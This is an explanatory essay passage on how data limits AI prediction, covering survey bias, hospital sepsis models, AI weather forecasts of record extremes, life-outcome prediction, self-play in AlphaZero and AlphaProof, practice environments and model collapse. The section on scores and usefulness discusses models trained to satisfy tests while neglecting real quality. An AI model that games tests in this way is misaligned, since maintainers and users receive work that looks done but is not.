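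Meng's formula applies to population averages, and he left predictions about individuals to a later paper. A model that predicts individual cases can do well with unrepresentative data if its inputs include whatever makes the two groups differ. If the boiler app collected the pressure gauge reading, a value near zero would mean low pressure for both callers and app users. A model given only the words "no heating" can't determine whether the pressure is low.

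The firm could still correct it by reweighting, which means adjusting for how common each kind of case is among the people who will use the model. Suppose it sent engineers to 100 randomly chosen app users who had no heating and found low pressure in 50 of them. The odds of low pressure would be 50 to 50 among app users, nine times the odds of 10 to 90 in the old records. Multiplying the model's odds by nine would raise an estimate of 10 percent to 50 percent, give or take ten points because the sample is small. Adding another two million service records would not fix the error. The correction assumes that low pressure leads to the same complaints in both groups. If app users describe it differently, the firm would need to train on their cases too.

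### Counting vaccinations

In 2021, American researchers had an unusual chance to check large surveys against the truth. Several surveys were asking adults whether they had been vaccinated against COVID-19, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three of them:

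| Survey | Responses per round | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 | 4.2 points |

An error of 17 points is typical of a random sample of about nine people. In a country of 255 million adults, a correlation of roughly 0.01 is enough to make 250,000 responses no more accurate than that sample. The surveys show that correlations large enough to ruin a survey occur in practice, even when the organisers have plenty of money and expertise. They don't test Meng's formula itself, which is algebra and always holds.

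The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination partly because it had too few people without college degrees, by nearly 20 percentage points, and its organisers didn't weight the answers by education. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Neither large survey adjusted for people's politics or how rural their area was, which may have affected both whether they got vaccinated and whether they responded.

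Better recruitment reduced error more than reweighting did. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of addresses, and lends tablets and internet access to people who have none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of Ipsos data using only age and gender, as in the Facebook survey, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for Facebook's own estimate from the same period. A smaller sample did not guarantee accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the CDC's figure.

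One polling organisation later weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the CDC's count of vaccinations, which guarantees the right vaccination rate but is possible only when such a count exists. AI developers have no comparable count for correcting most of the data they take from the web, where people also choose whether to write and what to write about.

### A sepsis model in different hospitals

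Medicine produces huge numbers of records, but each hospital has a different mix of patients and records them differently. One of the most widely used prediction models in American hospitals is for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality.

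Epic, which makes medical records software, built its first Epic Sepsis Model from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient who gets sepsis has a higher risk score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

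At an alert threshold Epic recommended, the model missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 percent of all stays. Only 7 percent of the sepsis cases were both caught by the model and not treated promptly by doctors. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

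The mix of patients explains some of this variation. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions. Sepsis may be harder to recognise in people who are already very ill. The developer and the testers also disagreed about what counted as a case of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 researchers objects that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not what matters to patients. A model can predict billing codes well but still be poor at identifying who is becoming ill.

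Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four hospital systems, all of which had tuned it first:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
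| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who got sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version's AUC at the same four systems was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second version's was higher at each. Local tuning probably helped, but Epic had also switched to a different kind of model and addressed other known faults. For example, the first version used antibiotics as an input, although doctors usually order them because they already suspect an infection.

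A hospital can't just copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases. Wong and colleagues also excluded the 10 to 30 percent of patients with sepsis who met the definition within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available.

Most alerts are false even when the model has a good AUC, because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 encounters in the Michigan analysis, about 41 involved sepsis. The model flagged 25 of these, along with 163 (17 percent) of the other 959. More data from other hospitals wouldn't change Michigan's mix of patients. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital check the model on its own patients and suppress repeated alerts. Local records help, but they don't make up for missing information about a patient who has just arrived.

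### Patients whom nobody tested

Even a hospital's own records can contain errors that tuning won't fix. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as a sepsis case only if staff had suspected an infection, meaning they had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If nobody suspected the infection, the patient was recorded as not having sepsis.

Researchers call this problem selective labels. The records contain an outcome only where someone decided to look for it or made a decision that allowed it to happen. Courts face this problem when predicting who will commit a crime while awaiting trial, because they can observe this only for defendants whom judges released. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid a loan.

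Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital feverish and confused. Doctors test 200 and find 40 infections, but miss another 40 among the 800 they don't test. If the hospital records the untested patients as healthy, the infection rate in its data is 4 percent, when the true rate is 8 percent. If it leaves them out, the rate in its data is 20 percent. A model trained on the first version of the data partly learns which patients doctors choose to test. Scoring the model against the same data won't reveal the problem, because a correct alert for any of the 40 missed patients would be marked as a false alarm.

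Better sampling can solve this if the hospital is willing to test some patients whom doctors would not otherwise test. If it tested 80 of the 800 untested patients, chosen at random, it would expect to find about four infections. That would suggest an infection rate of around 5 percent, or 40 missed cases among the 800, although the estimate could easily be off by half with such a small sample. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise and give the model correct examples to learn from. This is feasible for a blood test, but few hospitals would do it with a risky procedure.

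Sometimes the sampling happens by chance. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer studied tests for heart attack in emergency departments. Testing rates vary widely between shifts, and patients have little control over which shift is on duty, so the researchers could compare similar patients who were more or less likely to be tested. They found that doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and failed to test some high-risk patients who later became seriously ill or died. Their model found these mistakes in ordinary records, but they could confirm them only because they knew the patients' later outcomes and because the variation between shifts worked much like an experiment.

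The same gap exists for treatments, as in the earlier example of a drug that doctors gave mostly to the sickest patients. A randomised trial is the most reliable way to close it.

### What weather records made possible

Weather forecasting has few of these problems, which makes it one of the best cases for the data-scaling view. Instruments record calm days as well as storms, the laws of physics don't change, and forecasters can check every forecast against the actual weather within days. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They typically train on nearly four decades of this data, starting in 1979, with values for temperature, wind and pressure in each small square of a worldwide grid.

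This was enough for a network to learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that AI models can beat the best physics-based forecasts up to ten days ahead, including on the tracks of tropical cyclones. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

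Physics contributed to these networks' success, even though nobody programmed the equations of fluid motion into them. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining observations with a physics-based weather model, which estimates the weather at places and times that no instrument covered. Most AI forecasts also start from a physics-based estimate of the current weather. Hospitals and boiler firms have no comparable theory for filling gaps in their records.

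The remaining weakness is that the data cover rare events poorly. Forty years of data contain very few of the most violent storms and no examples of storms that would set a new record.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Sun and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet, an AI weather model, could learn from weaker storms how very strong ones behave. They removed from its training data every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. As controls, they trained versions on the full data and on data with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They tested every version on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

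The versions trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it. The version trained without them forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms went below 970. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. A forecaster could not have seen this problem in its ordinary scores, because it did as well as the other versions on everyday weather, weak cyclones and the tracks of strong ones.

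The data still included pressures below 988 hectopascals from winter storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help. Such storms get their energy differently, so their low pressure goes with a different pattern of winds. Examples from another tropical ocean were more useful. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, the model still forecast that storms there would intensify, and for three of the 13 it did about as well as the fully trained version. The model's skill carried over between places where storms involve the same process, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

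FourCastNet is an early model, and Sun and colleagues could only speculate that newer ones would behave the same way. The experiment is still valuable because they controlled exactly what was in the model's training data, which isn't possible with a finished commercial system.

### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used real records instead of removing data. They listed every occasion in 2020 when the temperature or wind at a place went beyond anything ERA5 contained for that place and month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave could produce many of them. Three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, mostly beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on ordinary days, but the physics-based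 forecast was more accurate on the records at almost every lead time.

The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the highest value in their training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating, and expected newer models that forecast probabilities to have the same problem.

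Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair. Developers had trained the three AI models to minimise squared error, and the best way to do that is to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a city's record is 38°C, and Thursday has a 30 percent chance of reaching 41°C and a 70 percent chance of reaching 35°C. The average is 36.8°C, so the AI model would not forecast a record, even if it had the odds exactly right. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, so it will sometimes show 41°C.

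Wessel and colleagues therefore compared three systems that each produce about 50 or more possible outcomes: Google DeepMind's AI models WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. For record heat in 2022, forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error was 24 percent lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21 percent lower.

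| System | Heat records hotter than every outcome it forecast |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 39–45% |
| The same ensemble after statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |

Much of the physics-based ensemble's problem was that its forecasts were too similar to one another. A simple statistical correction reduced its rate of complete misses to the AI models' level, but improved its Brier score for records by only 14 percent, so the AI models still scored clearly better.

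The result depends partly on which dataset is treated as the true weather. ERA5 and ECMWF's more detailed operational analysis each contain more than 600,000 heat records for 2022, but they agree on only about 317,000. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the two AI models lost most of their lead, and at some hours the physics-based ensemble was better at forecasting records. The AI models did better again when forecasts were compared with readings from 5,778 weather stations. However, all the systems look worse against station readings. Between 50 and 52 percent of station records were hotter than anything the AI models forecast, and 62 to 63 percent were hotter than anything in the physics-based ensemble.

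*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports Wessel and colleagues using a different method. It measures how accurate each forecast could be after ideal statistical correction. By this measure, even the older AI models outperform the physics-based one on record-breaking events. Zhang's group is now testing probabilistic AI models too, according to Physics World.

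For heat, the newer evidence favours the AI models, though it covers only one year. It doesn't overturn the FourCastNet experiment, which was a harder test because Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones in every region from the training data. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Madrid, so a model's training data can include many similar days from elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

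AI models still have trouble forecasting cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three probabilistic models on 178 storms. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. But FGN and the operational version of GenCast (which Wessel and colleagues call WeatherGen) underestimated the strongest winds in the first days of a forecast, while the physics-based ensemble's error stayed within 10 percent.

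The training data may be part of the cause. ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones, and the AI models' storms were about as strong as those in ERA5 even after developers had trained the models further on the more detailed analysis. More years of ERA5 would contain the same flaw. Unusual paths can also be a problem. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

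Physical knowledge is the best way so far to predict events outside the historical record, because the same equations apply to unprecedented storms. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models side by side. They also suggest building physical laws into the networks and adding simulated extremes to the training data. Simulating those extremes would rely on a physics-based model.

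### Predicting how lives turn out

No equations exist for how a child will do at school. The Fragile Families Challenge, run by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues, tested how well data alone could predict such outcomes. It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families, many with unmarried parents, from a child's birth. The researchers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables covering birth to age nine, along with the outcomes at age 15 for some of the families. The teams had to predict six outcomes for the remaining families: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had been evicted or was in material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training.

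*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports that the best predictions were not very accurate. The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which means their squared error was about 20 percent and 5 percent lower than if they had predicted the average for everyone. A simple statistical model with four variables chosen by a researcher did almost as well as the best machine learning.

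Salganik and colleagues also found that the teams' errors depended much more on the family than on the method. If a child did much better at school than one team expected, the other teams had usually missed it too. This suggests that the data lacked something important, or that the outcome depended on later events. It isn't proof, because all the teams learned from the same families, of which there were only about 2,000. With so few examples and 13,000 variables to choose among, different methods can easily make the same mistakes.

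Later researchers have used far larger records. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a network called life2vec on Danish registers of about six million people, with dated entries for jobs, income, addresses and medical diagnoses. They used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. In a test group of whom about half had died, around 78 percent of its predictions were correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing and lower scores for the other methods they tried.

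This shows that detailed records can help a good deal in predicting some outcomes, but death is probably easier to predict than school grades because serious illness often appears in medical records first. The score also comes from an artificial mix of people. Suppose 15 in 1,000 people die in four years, and the model is right about 78 percent of those who die and 78 percent of those who survive. It would flag 12 of the 15 who die, along with 217 who survive.

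Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Some causes happened after the survey, the survey didn't ask about others, and it measured some badly. A larger sample would help a model learn from the survey's answers, but it wouldn't add the missing causes or fix the poor measurements.

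### Error that more rows cannot remove

In practice, the size of the irreducible error depends on what the data records about each case. Suppose the boiler firm wants to predict which boilers in a large group of identical ones will fail next winter, and it knows only their age. Thirty percent of them will fail. The best possible forecast is 30 percent for each boiler, which gives a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Adding the same kind of records for a billion more such boilers would not change that score.

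Now suppose the firm also records whether each house has hard water. Half the boilers are in hard-water areas, where 50 percent fail, and half are in soft-water areas, where 10 percent do. The best forecast for each boiler is now the failure rate for its area. The score becomes the average of 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.1 × 0.9, which is 0.17, so recording water hardness has removed about a fifth of an error that looked irreducible.

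Putting sensors inside the boilers or forecasting a week ahead instead of a season might lower it further. But some failures will depend on events that haven't happened yet, such as whether a builder drills through a pipe in January. There is no known way to predict those failures, so a good model can only give well-calibrated probabilities, which may still help a firm decide how many spare pumps to stock.

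Researchers often can't tell how much of a prediction error is irreducible. The weak results of the Fragile Families Challenge could come from missing variables, too few families or chance, and each would call for a different response. If forecasts stay poor as researchers add cases, measure more variables and improve their methods, that is good evidence of chance, but few social scientists have been able to vary all three.

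### When the world changes

Data that was representative when it was collected can also become unrepresentative later. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Samuel Finlayson and colleagues describe how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients so much that the model was raising spurious alerts. More data from before the pandemic would not have prevented this, because it would have included no COVID-19 patients.

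Google's attempt to track flu from people's searches is an older example. Bradley and colleagues recount that in February 2013, its estimate of flu-like illness was more than twice the CDC's. Searches are a biased sample of illness, and what people search for also shifts with the news and with changes to the search engine.

Weather changes more slowly, but a warming climate keeps producing temperatures that are rare or absent in data from past decades. Developers can handle this gradual change by retraining models on data from recent years, because each day's observations provide new examples of the outcomes the models need to predict.

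A useful model can change the outcomes it predicts. If doctors respond to a sepsis alert with early antibiotics and the patient recovers before any organ damage, the alert may look like a false alarm in the patient's record. Retraining the model on such records would teach it not to flag patients like those it had helped most. To avoid this, a hospital could hide a small random share of alerts and compare outcomes, but doctors may reasonably refuse to withhold a warning that could save someone's life.

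Retraining works best where outcomes arrive quickly. To predict a nine-year-old's grades at 15, a model has to learn from children who were nine at least six years ago. Schools may have changed how they teach and mark since then. Researchers can collect data on more children each year, but they still have to wait six years for the grades of today's nine-year-olds.

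## Whether missing data can be made

In some domains, developers who lack data can make it. A chess program can play a game against itself in a few seconds, and the result counts as much as that of any other game. Data on how children turn out, however, arrives only as fast as children grow up.

The biggest successes so far use reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's attempts. Developers train the model on the results, often keeping only the attempts that pass, and the improved model then makes the next batch.

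Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem only once in 100 tries, and nobody has a worked solution to show it. The developers give it 1,000 of these problems and let it try each one 100 times. The chance that all 100 attempts at a problem fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the model should solve around 630 of the problems at least once. The developers would then have correct solutions to those problems without a person having written any.

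This depends on the checker finding the 1,000 or so good attempts among 100,000. If it wrongly passed 5 percent of the bad ones, it would let through 4,950, and five-sixths of the new training data would be wrong. Checking also has to be fast and inexpensive. At one second per check, a computer gets through 100,000 attempts in 28 hours, but testing 100,000 boiler diagnoses at £80 a visit would cost £8 million.

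A model that never succeeds learns nothing from such a checker. If it succeeded once in a billion attempts, all 100,000 attempts would almost certainly fail. So it needs either some initial skill or tasks that start out easy.

### One round of AlphaZero

AlphaZero gets suitably easy tasks by playing against itself, because its opponent is always exactly as good as it is. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from only the rules.

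Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. At first the weights are random, so both outputs are useless. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that have a high p and have rarely been tried in earlier simulations. The program then picks its move, usually one that came up often in the simulations. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.

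Each position in the game is now a training example. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the error to reduce is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where π is the share of simulations that went to each move, and the sum runs over all the moves. Suppose the network gave a knight move a probability of 0.10 and forecast a result of 0.1, but the search spent 480 of its 800 simulations on that move and the player went on to win. The forecast contributes (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, to the error. The knight move contributes −0.6 × log(0.10), or 1.38, which would fall to 0.31 if the network had given the move a probability of 0.6. Training pushes the network towards the search's opinion of the move and the actual result of the game.

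The search usually improves on the network's first guess because it looks ahead using the exact rules. The network gradually learns to produce, without searching, what used to take 800 simulations, so the next search starts from better guesses.

AlphaZero played 44 million chess games against itself in nine hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips. It then beat Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It also discovered on its own the 12 openings that people play most, so self-play recreated part of the human record as well as going beyond it.

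A network trained on one game can't play a different one well, so DeepMind had to generate another 24 million games for shogi and 21 million for Go. It could generate these games because the rules of a board game are a perfect simulator, which gives the position after any move, and a perfect checker, which gives the winner.

### One round of AlphaProof

Mathematics has an equally strict checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which combines Lean with a search much like AlphaZero's.

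Suppose the task is to prove that for every whole number n there is a larger prime number. AlphaProof's network reads the goal as Lean displays it, suggests some next steps and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. One suggestion might be to let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. Lean carries out the step and shows what remains to be proved. Soon two goals remain, to prove that p is prime and that p is larger than n. For the second, AlphaProof might find that if p were no larger than n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore their difference, 1, which is impossible. If a suggested step is invalid, Lean returns an error and the search tries another.

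Each step subtracts one point from the score, which encourages short proofs. When a proof splits into separate goals, the score depends on the longest branch, so the network learns to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. Once Lean accepts a complete proof, the training software adjusts the network to suggest steps like those that worked.

A system learning to prove theorems needs a different statement to start from each time, whereas every chess game starts from the same position. AlphaProof's team therefore trained a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced around 80 million formal statements. Many didn't match the original problem, but this hardly mattered, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. A scheduling program randomly assigned it one of the two tasks.

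People had supplied a lot of data before the loop began, and AlphaProof itself generated mostly the answers. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on some 300,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that Lean's users maintain.

For the hardest problems, it also made its own practice questions. It generated variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, trained on those, and then returned to the original. Hubert and colleagues give these results for problems they had kept out of training:

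| Average computing time per problem, on one chip | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days of practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days of practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

(The Putnam is a yearly competition for undergraduates in North America.)

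With the most practice, AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20.3 percent of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The learning method was the same for both subjects, and Lean checks proofs in both equally strictly, so an exact checker is not enough to make a subject easy.

### What happened in mathematics

In *A Data limited future*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, Hobson (2022) predicted that AI would do well only where it had a great deal of data. When a commenter said they expected large language models to solve Putnam problems, Hobson replied that the Putnam archive held about 240 questions from 20 years, and "You can't train a neural net to do much with just 240 examples." He didn't doubt that a billion similar questions with answers would be enough to train one. He also conceded that formal proofs suit self-play,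 but thought the hard part would be linking them to mathematics as people write it.

Hobson was right that 240 examples were too few, but overestimated how long the shortage would hold AI back. Developers made the missing data by translating a million existing problems into Lean and using Lean to check the answers. AlphaProof then solved more than half of a set of Putnam problems it had never trained on.

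Progress sped up after that. In July 2025, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, was about 5 percent. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Those problems had known answers, but in October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 percent of the 372 were complete solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. The typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about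 how the prime numbers are spread out.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. A computer can sometimes disprove a conjecture by searching through examples until one breaks it, which might have made this progress less impressive. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

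Pretraining on an enormous amount of mathematics and training on checked attempts probably both contributed to this, but outsiders can't tell how much each did because companies publish little about their training. Only 42 percent of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, so its model could evidently do a lot of mathematics in ordinary prose.

### What a proof checker leaves out

Alpöge's proof originally had 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled it and several independent checking programs had accepted it. A 76,000-line version followed a week later. 听雨 (2026), in *黎曼猜想证明通过独立验证*, reports that researchers at MIT and the University of Waterloo rebuilt it from the source code and ran six checkers on it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT then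 used it in Lean to derive a known limit on the error in estimates of how many primes there are. So people can use a checked result to derive others without wondering whether it is sound.

Before any of this, experts had to confirm that the Lean statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. No program could do that for them, because a proof checker only verifies whether a proof establishes the given statement. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes a few lines to state, but nobody could describe what makes a good nurse so briefly.

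A checked proof can also be very hard to understand. Two days after the release, Maier wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole argument. A prose version had passed 250,000 pages before Alpöge decided not to publish it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expects some to follow once people understand the ideas, as has usually happened in mathematics.

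Lean also doesn't show which questions are worth asking. Hubert and colleagues say that giving AI a sense of which mathematics is interesting is an open problem, and that research requires inventing new concepts as well as solving problems with existing ones.

Once someone has written down a mathematical statement, a computer contains everything needed to settle it, whereas whether a new pump will keep a house warm depends on facts about the house that the computer may not have. The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can go beyond the human record wherever a computer can check the answers. They are much weaker evidence about repairs or nursing, where they are relevant only if skill in mathematics carries over.

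### Building places to practise

Software developers can get fairly close to Lean's certainty by running tests. AI companies therefore buy or build practice environments where a model can attempt a realistic job and get a score. A typical environment needs files and tools, an instruction, and a checker that the model can't easily fool.

The checker is often the hard part. One solution is to start from something people have already built. Forethought describes environments in which a model must recreate a complex piece of real software. The checker can run the original and the copy on the same inputs and compare what they do, so nobody has to specify every correct answer in advance.

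Another way to make data is to break something that works. An engineer at the boiler firm could make a pump seize in a workshop and ask a model to find the fault from the readings. She would know the answer because she caused the fault. Forethought argues more generally that setting and checking a difficult problem is easier than solving it, which is why experts can already build environments that train models beyond the experts' own level. But the engineer would create only the faults she thought of, and the workshop wouldn't show how often each occurs in people's homes.

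At the rate Reed gives for Mechanize, one engineer-week per environment, one person would need 40,000 hours, or 20 years of work, to build a thousand environments. But if a model makes 10,000 attempts in each environment, each attempt takes only 14 seconds of the engineer's time. A banker who spends an afternoon building a demonstration spreadsheet produces one example. This difference helps explain why companies pay for environments. However, 10,000 attempts at one job teach a model much less than one attempt at each of 10,000 jobs, and the supply of engineers still limits how many different jobs the environments can cover.

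### Scores and usefulness

A high score in such an environment doesn't guarantee useful work. For example, maintainers would reject some of the fixes that pass SWE-bench. A fix can pass the tests and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions, or break something that nobody wrote a test for.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR found a larger gap than Reed reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early that year, attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. It passed the tests about 38 percent of the time, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to merge without further work. The study was small, and the model is now far out of date.

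The scores can still be useful despite a gap of this size. Suppose a model's pass rate rises from 40 to 80 percent and maintainers accept half of the passing fixes each time. The share of faults it properly repairs then doubles too, from 20 to 40 percent. But if training has taught it to satisfy the tests and neglect everything else, maintainers might accept only 30 percent of the passing fixes after the rise, and the share properly repaired would grow only from 20 to 24 percent. Developers can't distinguish these cases from the pass rate alone, so they have to keep asking maintainers to judge at least a sample of the fixes.

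So far, models seem to be improving on more than automatically scored tests. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which depend on human judges, have also risen steeply. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of that rise came from practice environments, but it would be hard to explain if models had been learning only to fool the tests.

### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write text for pretraining. Unlike a Lean proof, most of this text is not checked for truth by a program.

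Researchers have known for several years that training models on text written by other models can make them worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Later models did worse and worse on real text. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The researchers called this decline model collapse.

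When models train on records written by other models, rare cases tend to disappear first. Suppose a boiler fault accounts for one record in 1,000, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new records. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) that none of them mentions the fault. If so, a model trained only on those records can't learn about the fault or pass it on. If the fault does survive, it can still be lost in the next round. Common faults gradually take up a larger share of the data, even though no individual record looks wrong.

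Shumailov's group also tried keeping a random tenth of the original text in every round, and the damage was then minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens if developers keep all the earlier data and add each new batch to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error stays within a fixed limit. If each round replaces the data, the error after n rounds is n times what it was after the first. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

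1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first round's, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. After ten rounds the multiple is 10 in one case and no more than 1.55 in the other, and it never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

Developers usually keep their old data, so a sudden collapse of mainstream models was never very likely. But old data won't help with anything new. If AI writes most of the forum posts about boilers that go on sale next year, text from 2020 can't be used to correct errors in those posts.

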